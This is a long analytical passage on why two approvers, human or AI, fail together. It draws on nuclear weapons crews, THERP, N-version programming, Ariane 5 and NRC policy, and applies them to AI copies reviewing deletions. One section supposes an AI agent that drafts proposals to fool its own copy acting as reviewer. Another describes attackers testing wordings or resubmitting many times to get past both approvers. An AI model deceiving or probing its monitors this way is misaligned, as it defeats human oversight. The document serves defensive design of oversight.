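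The crew that opened the storage facility should have established what every missile in it contained before anyone did anything else, but did not do so properly. The convoy crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the aircrew then each had to verify the payload, and none of them followed the procedure. The convoy crew at Barksdale followed it and found the warheads.

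These were successive checks by separate groups, which in theory should have given more protection than a single pair. The Defense Science Board traced the failure to habits the groups shared. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but crews had begun to save time by starting the next job before the check was finished, and on that day they were already hitching up the trailer. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. The formal handover of bomber weapons, with serial numbers and signatures, had lapsed. Some of the other crews the board's task force talked to did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload required them to look at it.

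Each group at Minot could rely on the work order and on the groups before it, so the failure did not require them to conspire or even to make the same mistake separately. A copy of an AI model that received the same work order might have made the same assumption. But software has an advantage here, because a company can program its system to reject any approval until the reviewer has queried the missile's serial number or, in our example, the contents of the archive. Such a program does not let reviewers gradually drop the step over years, as crews under time pressure can.

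Missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared an incentive to cheat. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of them had cheated on a monthly proficiency test or had known of the cheating and kept quiet. Some had passed answers by text message. The pass mark was 90 percent, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said officers felt driven to score 100 because commanders used the results to decide promotions.

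The officers had all passed individual screening and had a duty to report one another. Neither safeguard prevented the cheating, because the officers were all under the same pressure and a report would have harmed colleagues who were doing what many others did. The case also shows how vetting can fail. The Air Force relied on the tests as evidence that each member of a launch crew knew the job, but when crew members share answers, both may be certified when only one of them knows the material.

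### When an extra guard lowers security

The political scientist Scott Sagan generalized from problems of this kind in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security, for three reasons. In a *common-mode error*, one cause defeats several guards at once, so additional guards add less than one would expect from their number. In *social shirking*, which is the same problem as loafing, each guard leaves the work to the others. In *overcompensation*, people who feel better protected take greater risks.

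In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system on a computer and added guards step by step. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it can't show how often real guard forces have these problems.

Bunn accepted Sagan's concern in a reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, and added other concerns, including that guards may stop believing they are valued members of a team. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that the effects he described had occurred at some US plants after regulators ordered tighter security. But he also pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit.

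Bunn's point is even stronger for a two-person rule. An extra guard with keys could let an attacker in, whereas a second officer whose consent is required can't do anything alone. The worst the second officer can do is agree to everything, which leaves the organization as secure as it was with one person unless the first officer becomes less careful. Sagan's second and third mechanisms describe how this can happen, and the figures for less experienced nurses are suggestive but inconclusive evidence of it. A company that adds a second AI approval takes the same risk with its administrators, who may look less closely at a deletion that already has two approvals in the log.

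### Choosing a different partner

The hospital and laboratory figures do not transfer directly to weapons crews. Nurses give many doses in a shift, and Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 25 percent of doses involve some error. In the 2026 trial, there were 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses. Weapons crews follow more detailed procedures and face much heavier penalties, which should make them more careful. But they hardly ever find a live warhead where an inert one should be, and people who never find anything wrong tend to stop looking. Reviews of nuclear incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate for weapons crews either, because they cover failed checks and leave out the many occasions when a partner prevented a mistake.

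The mechanisms are likely to carry over better than the numbers. At Minot, as on the ward, people no longer really made the routine checks, and at Malmstrom, as in the dice game, both partners wanted the same gain. Vetting and military discipline may make these problems rarer, but they did not remove them.

An organization that knows why two people aren't independent can often fix the problem by changing the partner. A hospital can pair experienced nurses with each other for the most dangerous drugs, or have someone outside the junior nurse's chain of command do the check. A company can choose an approver whose bonus does not depend on the deal. Schikora notes that anti-corruption bodies recommend staff rotation alongside the four-eyes principle. A new partner has had less time to learn the pair's shortcuts or accumulate favors.

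Rotation helps only if the new partner lacks the old one's weakness. Replacing one Minot crew with another would have done little if both had learned the same shortcuts. The crew that found the warheads worked at a different base. Rotating copies of a model helps even less, because each replacement has a new context but the same weights.

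## The probability that both parties fail together

The value of a second approval depends on how often both parties wrongly approve the same request. Suppose the company in the backups example receives many improper deletion requests, and each of its two approvers wrongly accepts a share *p* of them. If *p* is 0.01, each accepts one improper request in a hundred. A deletion needs both approvals, so an improper deletion goes ahead only if both approvers make the mistake on the same request.

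If each approver has a probability *p* of approving an improper request, and their errors are independent, the probability that both approve it is *p*². When *p* is 0.01, two approvers let through one improper request in ten thousand, compared with one in a hundred for a single approver. If the second approver errs whenever the first does, the rate stays at one in a hundred and the second approver adds no protection.

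### Partly related errors

Most pairs fall between these extremes. The *error correlation*, written φ (the Greek letter phi), measures where. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If both parties have the same error rate, the chance that both err is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance for an independent pair, and the second is what the relation between their errors adds. Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the second party errs when the first already has:

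φ + (1 − φ)*p*

Nuclear engineers have used this expression for decades. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook dates from 1983, estimates how likely an operator's action is to fail after an earlier action has failed. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reduces the five equations to one, which is the expression above with different letters. With *p* at 0.01, the levels work out as follows.

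| THERP level | φ | Chance that the second party errs when the first has | Chance that both err | Compared with an independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% | the same |
| Low | 0.05 | 6% | 0.06% | 6 times |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 15% | 0.15% | 15 times |
| High | 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.505% | about 50 times |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | 100 times |

Even "low" dependence makes joint failure six times as likely. But according to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for its five values of φ and recommended revising them once data became available. Yang and Park's own estimates of φ, for eight pairs of actions by students on a reactor simulator, range from about 0.2 to 1, but each comes from only 12 to 16 trials.

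The formula gives a φ of about 0.49 for the nurses in the 2026 trial of double-checking, and about 0.17 for the experienced nurses among them. The formula can't distinguish shared blind spots from social loafing.

### Why copies tend to err on the same cases

φ measures how far two parties' errors coincide but does not explain why they do. An explanation that suits copies well comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such programs would tend to fail together even if the teams had no influence on each other, because some inputs are harder than others.

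Their central quantity, θ(*x*) (θ is "theta"), is the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on a particular input *x*. For an AI model, θ(*x*) can stand for the chance that an instance errs on case *x*. If the company ran its reviewer a thousand times on the same improper request and the reviewer approved it 300 times, θ for that request would be about 0.3. The average of θ over all cases is the error rate *p*.

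When two copies judge the same case without seeing each other's work, the software draws each copy's words separately. Their errors on that case are therefore independent, and the chance that both err is θ(*x*)². The overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² over all cases, which is usually larger than the square of the average θ.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails 25 percent of the time. Instead, both land tails 26 percent of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because they always share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

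The size of the excess follows from a little algebra. The *variance* of θ is the average of (θ − *p*)², a measure of how much the difficulty differs between cases. Multiplied out, (θ − *p*)² is θ² − 2*p*θ + *p*². Since the average of θ is *p*, the average of the whole expression is the average of θ² minus *p*². Therefore

chance that both copies err = *p*² + variance of θ

A variance can't be negative, so on average two copies judging the same cases in the same context can't do better than an independent pair. They do equally well only if every case is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Comparing this formula with the earlier one shows that φ for two copies is the variance of θ divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

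Three models with the same error rate of 1 percent show how much the variance matters:

- *All errors random.* Every improper request has the same 1 percent chance of getting past an instance. The variance is zero, and both copies err in 0.01 percent of cases.
- *All errors systematic.* The model always approves a particular 1 percent of improper requests and never approves the others. Both copies err in 1 percent of cases, so the second copy is useless.
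- *Half of each.* The model always approves 0.5 percent of improper requests, and has a chance of about 0.5 percent of approving any other. Both copies err in about 0.5 percent of cases, some fifty times the independent figure. Nearly all of this comes from the systematic half.

Two copies can share an error even if each makes it only some of the time. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of approving each request in a particular 2 percent of improper requests, and never approves the rest. Its error rate is again 1 percent, and two copies both err in 2% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent of cases, the same as when half the errors are systematic. The company therefore can't tell from the joint failure rate of two copies which kind of model it has. A third copy would halve that rate for this model but would hardly change it for the one with systematic errors.

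*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this theory by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), focuses on a system with the same structure as a two-person rule. Two programs monitor an industrial plant, and either can shut it down on its own, so the protection fails only if both fail. In the review's invented example, 99 percent of the demands on the system are so easy that no program fails on them. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of all demands, and two such programs both fail on 0.37 percent. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 0.003 percent. Once one program has failed, the other has a 64 percent chance of failing on the same demand, because the first failure is strong evidence that the demand is hard.

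Identical copies of an ordinary program are worse still. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, if all copies face the same demands, a design fault that makes one fail makes them all fail. For such a program, θ is always 0 or 1. Two copies of an AI model have some advantage because random drawing lets them reach different answers. The company loses most of that advantage if it sets the software to choose the most probable words every time, as it might do to get consistent answers.

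The formula also assumes that the reviewer has a fresh context. If the reviewer sees the first instance's argument for the deletion, the probability of joint failure can exceed the average of θ².

### Measuring the joint rate

In conventional software, θ is nearly impossible to measure because an engineer would need many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues note that a real project does not have them. A company that uses an AI model can estimate the average of θ² by running the model twice on each of many test requests and counting how often both runs are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for pairs of different models. Each model answers every question five times, and pairing each answer from one model with each answer from the other gives up to 25 pairs per question.

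But estimating rare failures well requires many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 46,000 demands without a failure to give 99 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in ten thousand. To show with that confidence that its pair reaches the independent figure of 0.01 percent, the company would need about 46,000 improper test requests, none of which got past both copies. The company can probably generate and run that many, but it is harder to make them resemble the improper requests it will really receive, and the estimate is of little use if they don't.

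### Two different models, or one model in two contexts

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which allows for teams with different methods. For two AI models A and B, each has its own chance of error on each case, θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*). The chance that both err on a case is the product of the two, and the average over all cases is

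*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The *covariance* is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose each model has fixed blind spots covering 1 percent of cases. If the blind spots coincide completely, both models err in 1 percent of cases. If half of them coincide, both err in 0.5 percent. If they overlap only as much as chance would produce, both err in 0.01 percent and the covariance is zero. If they don't overlap at all, the models never err together, which is better than if their errors were independent.

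Negative covariance is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming it in a real application. A mixed pair's advantage over copies does not depend on it, however. Because (θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)² is never negative, θ<sub>A</sub> × θ<sub>B</sub> is never more than the average of θ<sub>A</sub>² and θ<sub>B</sub>². Averaged over all cases, a mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the two same-model pairs do on average. If two copies of A fail together as often as two copies of B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than either, and less often unless A and B are equally likely to fail on every case.

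Pairing a model with a different but weaker one can be worse than pairing it with a copy of itself. If model A's errors are all random and occur in 1 percent of cases, two copies of A fail together in 0.01 percent of cases. Replacing one copy with model B, which always fails on a particular 10 percent of cases, raises the joint rate to 0.1 percent, even though B's errors are unrelated to A's. Whether to use a less capable but different model therefore depends on how systematic the better model's errors are. If they are entirely systematic, a second copy catches none of them, so any partner that catches a few is an improvement.

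The same formula covers copies with different contexts, with θ<sub>A</sub> for the model under one set of instructions and θ<sub>B</sub> for the model under the other. New instructions help to the extent that they lower the reviewer's error rate or change which requests it is likely to get wrong. The size of either effect cannot be derived from the formula.

The theory also applies to parties that are not programs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends these ideas to failures with a common cause in systems other than software. A human administrator has some chance of error on each request, so the formula also applies to a person paired with an AI instance, although a person can't give a fresh answer to the same request a thousand times.

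### When someone chooses the case

All of these rates are averages over cases and assume that improper requests arrive by chance. An attacker who writes the request can pick the case, so the relevant figure is the highest chance of any request getting past both approvers, not the average. For copies in the same context, this is the highest value of θ², so the request most likely to deceive one copy is also the most likely to deceive the other.

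If the model's errors are all random, an attacker gains nothing by choosing which request to send, because every request has a 0.01 percent chance of getting past both copies. If the errors are half random and half systematic, the average chance is 0.5 percent, but an attacker who finds one of the model's blind spots succeeds every time. Even if the company reduced the blind spots to one request in a million and its measured failure rate looked excellent, an attacker who found that request would still succeed every time.

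With two different models, the attacker needs a single request for which θ<sub>A</sub> × θ<sub>B</sub> is high. A request that always deceives A but has only the usual 1 percent chance of deceiving B succeeds 1 percent of the time, whereas it would always succeed against two copies of A. The second model gives this protection only if no request is likely to deceive both. If such requests are very rare, they hardly affect the covariance, so the two models can look independent on average even though an attacker who knows one of these requests can probably deceive both.

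Copies also make it easier to find a wording that both approvers will accept, because an attacker with access to the same model can test wordings privately on a single session. If the approvers run different models, the same wording has to work on both, and the attacker may not know which model the second approver runs.

The attacker may be the first instance. An agent set on deleting the archive decides when to propose the deletion and how to describe it. Since it has the same weights as the reviewer, it can draft several versions and submit the one that it would find most convincing as reviewer. The company's tests on ordinary requests would be a poor guide to how the reviewer handles such a proposal. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a reliability figure for software holds only for the environment in which engineers measured it, and someone who selects the hardest requests deliberately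 creates a different environment.

An attacker can also exploit random errors by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of getting past both approvers, an attacker who makes about 7,000 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A person could hardly submit that many requests to a colleague, but a program could do so in a day. Limiting resubmissions and reporting the first refusals therefore matter more with AI approvers than with human ones.

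### The cost of wrongful refusals

Adding a second approver can also block more proper requests, because either approver can refuse one. Suppose each wrongly refuses 2 percent of proper requests. If they decide independently, both approve a proper request 96.04 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.98), so the pair blocks about 4 percent. Two identical copies refuse the same requests and block only 2 percent. If the refusals have a correlation (φ) of 0.5, the pair blocks about 3 percent.

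Suppose the company tries both kinds of pair for a month and counts delays and complaints. The copies will look like the better choice because they never disagree, so they block half as many proper requests and nobody has to settle a dispute. But if they also agree on improper requests, the second copy will never stop one that the first has approved.

A reviewer that rarely refuses a proper request might still catch most of the improper ones that the first approver misses. Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals are different errors, and the two parties' errors can be more correlated for one type than for the other. Counting delays alone can't distinguish a useful reviewer from a copy that approves requests without checking them, so the company also has to send improper test requests.

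Whether an independent pair is worth using depends on how common improper requests are and how much harm they do. Suppose one request in a thousand is improper. Out of a million requests, a single approver with a 1 percent error rate wrongly approves an average of 10 of the 1,000 improper ones, as do two identical copies, while an independent pair approves 0.1. The independent pair also blocks about 19,600 more proper requests than a single approver does, or roughly 2,000 for each improper deletion it prevents. That is far too many for routine file cleaning, but it may be worthwhile for an archive that nobody can restore, especially if an administrator can reverse a wrongful refusal in a few minutes.

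### How many votes a pair is worth

Another way to express correlation is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a given panel. The formula for it comes from survey statistics, where researchers ask how much less they learn from similar people than from the same number of unrelated ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to panels of AI models.

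The derivation starts from the fact that an average of several votes is steadier than one vote. Record each judge's result on a case as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be the variance of one judge's results. If *n* judges are independent, the variance of their average is *v*/*n*. If *k* judges have correlation φ with one another, the variance of their total includes *v* once for each of the *k* judges, and φ*v* once for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ways to pick one judge and then a different one. The total therefore has variance *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)φ*v*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

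*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

The panel is as steady as *n* independent judges if this equals *v*/*n*, and solving for *n* gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For two parties, the formula becomes 2 / (1 + φ). It gives 2 votes if their errors are unrelated, 1.33 if φ is 0.5, and 1 if their errors are identical. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the result never exceeds 1/φ. The nine AI judges in Kohli had an average φ of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised this above about 2.6.

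The effective number of votes suits panels that average scores or decide by majority. It can badly mislead for a two-person rule, where the concern is a rare joint error. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a set of input difficulties that they considered reasonable to expect in practice. The average error rate is about 0.0002, nearly 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest input causes only one program in ten to fail. Two such programs fail together about 145 times as often as an independent pair would, even though their φ is only about 0.03 and they count as 1.94 effective votes, almost the same as two fully independent programs.

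How weak a given correlation is depends on how rare the errors are, because *p*² shrinks much faster than *p*. The joint failure rate divided by the rate for an independent pair is 1 + φ(1 − *p*)/*p*. With a φ of 0.1, the pair fails together 1.2 times as often as an independent pair if *p* is 0.3, about 11 times as often if *p* is 0.01, and about 1,000 times as often if *p* is 0.0001.

### From common errors to rare ones

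φ can change as errors become rarer, so a value measured on a difficult test, where a few hundred questions produce plenty of errors, may not apply to the rare errors that a two-person rule has to catch. Suppose a model is always wrong on 0.5 percent of cases and has a 20 percent chance of error on all the others. Its error rate is 20.4 percent, and two copies have a φ of about 0.02, because random errors far outnumber systematic ones. The developer then reduces the chance of error on the other cases to 0.5 percent, but the systematic errors remain. The error rate falls to 1 percent, and φ rises to about 0.5.

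If the company kept using the old φ of 0.02, it would expect both copies to err in about 0.03 percent of cases. The true figure is 0.5 percent, about 17 times as high. Each copy has become far more reliable, but the two still err together on the same cases as before.

Improving a model can also lower φ, if the developer removes systematic errors but leaves occasional ones. Systematic errors are easier to find and fix because they recur whenever someone repeats the test. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. The little evidence on AI points toward rising correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlated errors among more accurate models, but it compared different models rather than tracking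 one pair as its errors became rarer.

The judges Kohli tested erred on 28 to 36 percent of the items in the main dataset, and the nurses working alone missed about a third of the planted errors. Because these error rates are so high, the company cannot use either correlation to predict how often two approvers will both let through a request that each would wrongly approve only once in a hundred times, or once in ten thousand. To estimate that, it has to count joint failures on requests like the ones it expects to receive, including the hardest ones an attacker could find.

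## Duplicate and separately written software in safety engineering

Engineers encountered the problem of joint failure when they began installing two computers where one could do the job. A second computer protects well against broken parts, because two working computers seldom break at the same time. But software fails because its instructions are wrong for the situation, not because it wears out, and a copy contains the same instructions.

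### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. In its official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer would switch to the backup at once if it detected that the active unit had failed. The two units had identical hardware and software.

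The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number within that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The computer treated an error report from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket then broke up.

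The units shut down because their specification required them to stop after any software error of this kind. The Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Stopping the active unit would have been sensible if one of its components had broken, because the backup's components would almost certainly have been intact. But this error was in the design that both units shared, so the same acceleration triggered it in both and shut them down, although neither had a broken component.

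The people who checked the design also accepted the same mistaken reasoning. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this, and the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against flight path data. The Board recommended that reviews include people from outside the project and "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". A company could give its second approver the same instruction.

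A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the error before launch, which a duplicate unit could not have done. The project's full flight simulations used a software model instead of the real units, partly because the engineers considered them already proven.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The remedy that Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, having separate teams write the same program, is called *N-version programming*, where N is the number of versions. Knight and Leveson reported its best-known test in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether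 to launch an interceptor against a missile.

Every program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a heavily tested reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

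Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. The individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two of those 1,255 tests, eight programs failed.

The protection a second program would have given depended heavily on the pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, even though the two programmers worked on opposite sides of the country. Another Virginia program failed 1,149 times and another Irvine program 1,368 times, but they failed together only three times, close to the one or two expected by chance.

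An average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13, as estimated from the published counts. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as there would be if the programs failed independently. A second program would still have caught about 98 percent of the first one's failures, whereas an identical copy would have caught none.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Programmers could make these mistakes without copying each other, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Even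 the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that the programs were small and written by students for a class, with no prescribed development method and too little testing. Avizienis argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Michael Lyu pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

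The objection about students and small programs has some force, but the UCLA study also used students and programs of modest size. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than any the UCLA group had published. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults, as the UCLA study did, does not show whether failures are independent, because two programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated and sit in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent.

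Their most persuasive evidence came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. Again, the programs did not fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that reported this. A better process may well leave fewer shared faults, but the critics had offered no measurements of how many fewer. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not reduce correlated failures much.

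Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that two programs that fail on the same input do no harm if they give *different* wrong answers, because the disagreement exposes the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that has to keep working has failed if it gives no answer. Joseph's argument is reasonable for a system that can safely stop, but it doesn't help the company with the backups, because an approver can only say yes or no. If both approvers wrongly approve the deletion, their answers are identical, even if one misread the archive's date and the other misunderstood the company's policy.

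Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs written for this problem did not fail independently, and that engineers who assumed independence could overestimate a system's reliability. They did not claim that separate programs were useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. For critical systems in airliners, the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours.

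### Dissimilar computers in service

Aircraft designers were using separate programs before the dispute began. Knight and Leveson describe the computers that control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings of the Airbus A310. Two different programs run unsynchronized on two different types of microprocessor. The system constantly compares their outputs and disconnects after a short delay if they differ by more than a set amount. The crew can then fly and land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

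In both systems, disagreement leads to a safe state. Ariane 5 had no safe state, because a rocket can't pause in flight to resolve a disagreement between its computers. A two-person rule usually resembles the railway, because the archive stays where it is if one approver refuses.

The different microprocessors on the A310 protect against a flaw in one type of chip, and the different programs protect against one team's programming errors. Neither protects against an error in the requirements. Knight and Leveson point out that versions that must do the same job need a common description of it. Even separately written programs might have failed together on Ariane 5, because the specification left out the flight path that made the number too large.

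Researchers have also tried varying the specification. In one experiment, Kelly and Avizienis gave programmers specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so the same misunderstanding could appear in each. In another project, engineers wrote two independent specifications and compared them mathematically before programming began, which exposed errors that would have gone unnoticed with a single specification.

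The need to compare outputs also makes programs more alike. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, partly so that the programs could check each other as they ran. Knight and Leveson thought the resulting designs were practically identical, and had found that supposedly diverse programs in real systems often differed little. Similarly, if a company makes both approvers fill in the same checklist, their decisions become easier to compare, but both will miss whatever the checklist omits.

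N-version programming was expensive because each version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in it now that language models can write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, the same mistakes can appear in all of them, and the versions may be less diverse than those written by 27 students.

### The nuclear regulator's policy

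The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how much credit to give duplicate software in the systems that shut down reactors and keep them cool. A reactor has redundant channels for these tasks, so one can fail without loss of protection. The danger is a *common-cause failure*, in which several channels fail for the same reason. In 1969, before digital systems were common in this role, the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures.

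The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) starts from the premise that nobody can fully test most digital safety systems. It lists three features of redundant channels that may make them vulnerable: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and hidden dependencies or unexpected interactions. The NRC considers it unlikely that identical copies will fail together, but requires applicants to work out what would happen if they did.

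Under the NRC's 1993 policy, an applicant had to analyze each possible common-cause failure. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a *diverse means* of performing either that function or an adequate substitute. The applicant also had to document why the same fault was unlikely to disable those means. The control room also needed independent displays and controls so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand.

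Thirty years later the NRC made this policy more flexible. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the agency's staff proposed letting applicants use risk analysis to justify other protections, even for highly important systems with no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved an edited version in May 2023. According to *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), an applicant must now show that a common-cause failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it poses no significant risk. If the failure is significant and the other measures are inadequate, the plant still needs a diverse means of protection.

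Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to reliably estimate the probability of common-cause failures in digital systems. Under the revision, the staff would therefore not accept a numerical argument that better design had made these failures rarer in the most important systems. An applicant could instead use a deliberately pessimistic estimate and show that the added risk to the plant was tolerable. Liu and Ma (2026), in a report for the NRC, still describe common-cause failures as a challenge for risk assessment.

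In December 2025 the NRC proposed to amend its regulations in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*. The amendment would require designers of safety systems to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function, but would leave the choice of method to existing policy and guidance.

The policy accepts many kinds of diverse means. The backup may be automatic or manual, and it can be of a lower grade than the main system if it is good enough for the task. It need not do the same thing as the main system. NRC design criteria require reactors to control the nuclear reaction with two systems that work on different principles, and only one of them uses control rods. The company could apply the same idea by having its storage system keep every deleted archive for thirty days. That would protect against a wrongful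 approval without any second judgment, and a flaw in the model would not affect it unless an instance could change the retention setting.

### How far the comparison holds

Two copies of a model that receive the same instructions have at least two of the features on the NRC's list, identical software and identical requirements. They share any false belief or blind spot that training put into the weights, and any weakness that somebody planted deliberately, even if one copy is called the "reviewer". Both Ariane units had the faulty conversion in the same way, although one was called the "backup".

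Copies of an AI model are less like the two Ariane units in how their faults take effect. The Ariane units ran fixed instructions on almost the same measurements, so a value that was too large for one was too large for the other. A model's output is sampled randomly, so a second copy can catch some of the model's occasional errors, much as a backup unit protects against a broken component. But a second copy does not protect against an error that the model always makes, just as the second Ariane unit did not protect against the oversized value.

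Changing the reviewer's context can help even with a recurring error, if the context triggers that error. The A310's designers chose different chips to guard against chip faults and different programs to guard against program faults. A company that varies its reviewer's context also needs to specify which error it expects the change to prevent.

After the Ariane accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the original software with the actual flight path, so engineers knew exactly what to correct. A model's errors are harder to reproduce because its outputs vary, though the same variation gives a second copy a chance of catching them.

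Copies of a model therefore deserve more credit than duplicate software, but their occasional disagreements do not make them equal to separately written programs. Knight and Leveson's programs disagreed because different people made different mistakes, whereas two copies with the same context disagree only by chance.

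## Repeated runs of one model: which errors a second run catches

How much a second copy adds depends on how many of a model's errors vary from run to run. Researchers measure this by giving one model the same task many times. Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Researchers first used repeated runs to get better answers. Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency* in 2022, a method in which a model works through the same problem many times and the most common final answer is chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result for PaLM-540B, a Google model now long out of date. The model solved 56.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with one attempt each, and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 attempts. Voting helps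 because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. A model that is right in only 30 percent of its attempts can therefore still get the correct answer by vote if its wrong answers are scattered.

Better models gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that a model that solves 98 percent of a benchmark in one attempt needs only one attempt for most problems. Voting can also do harm, because when a model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 attempts lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems in its benchmark.

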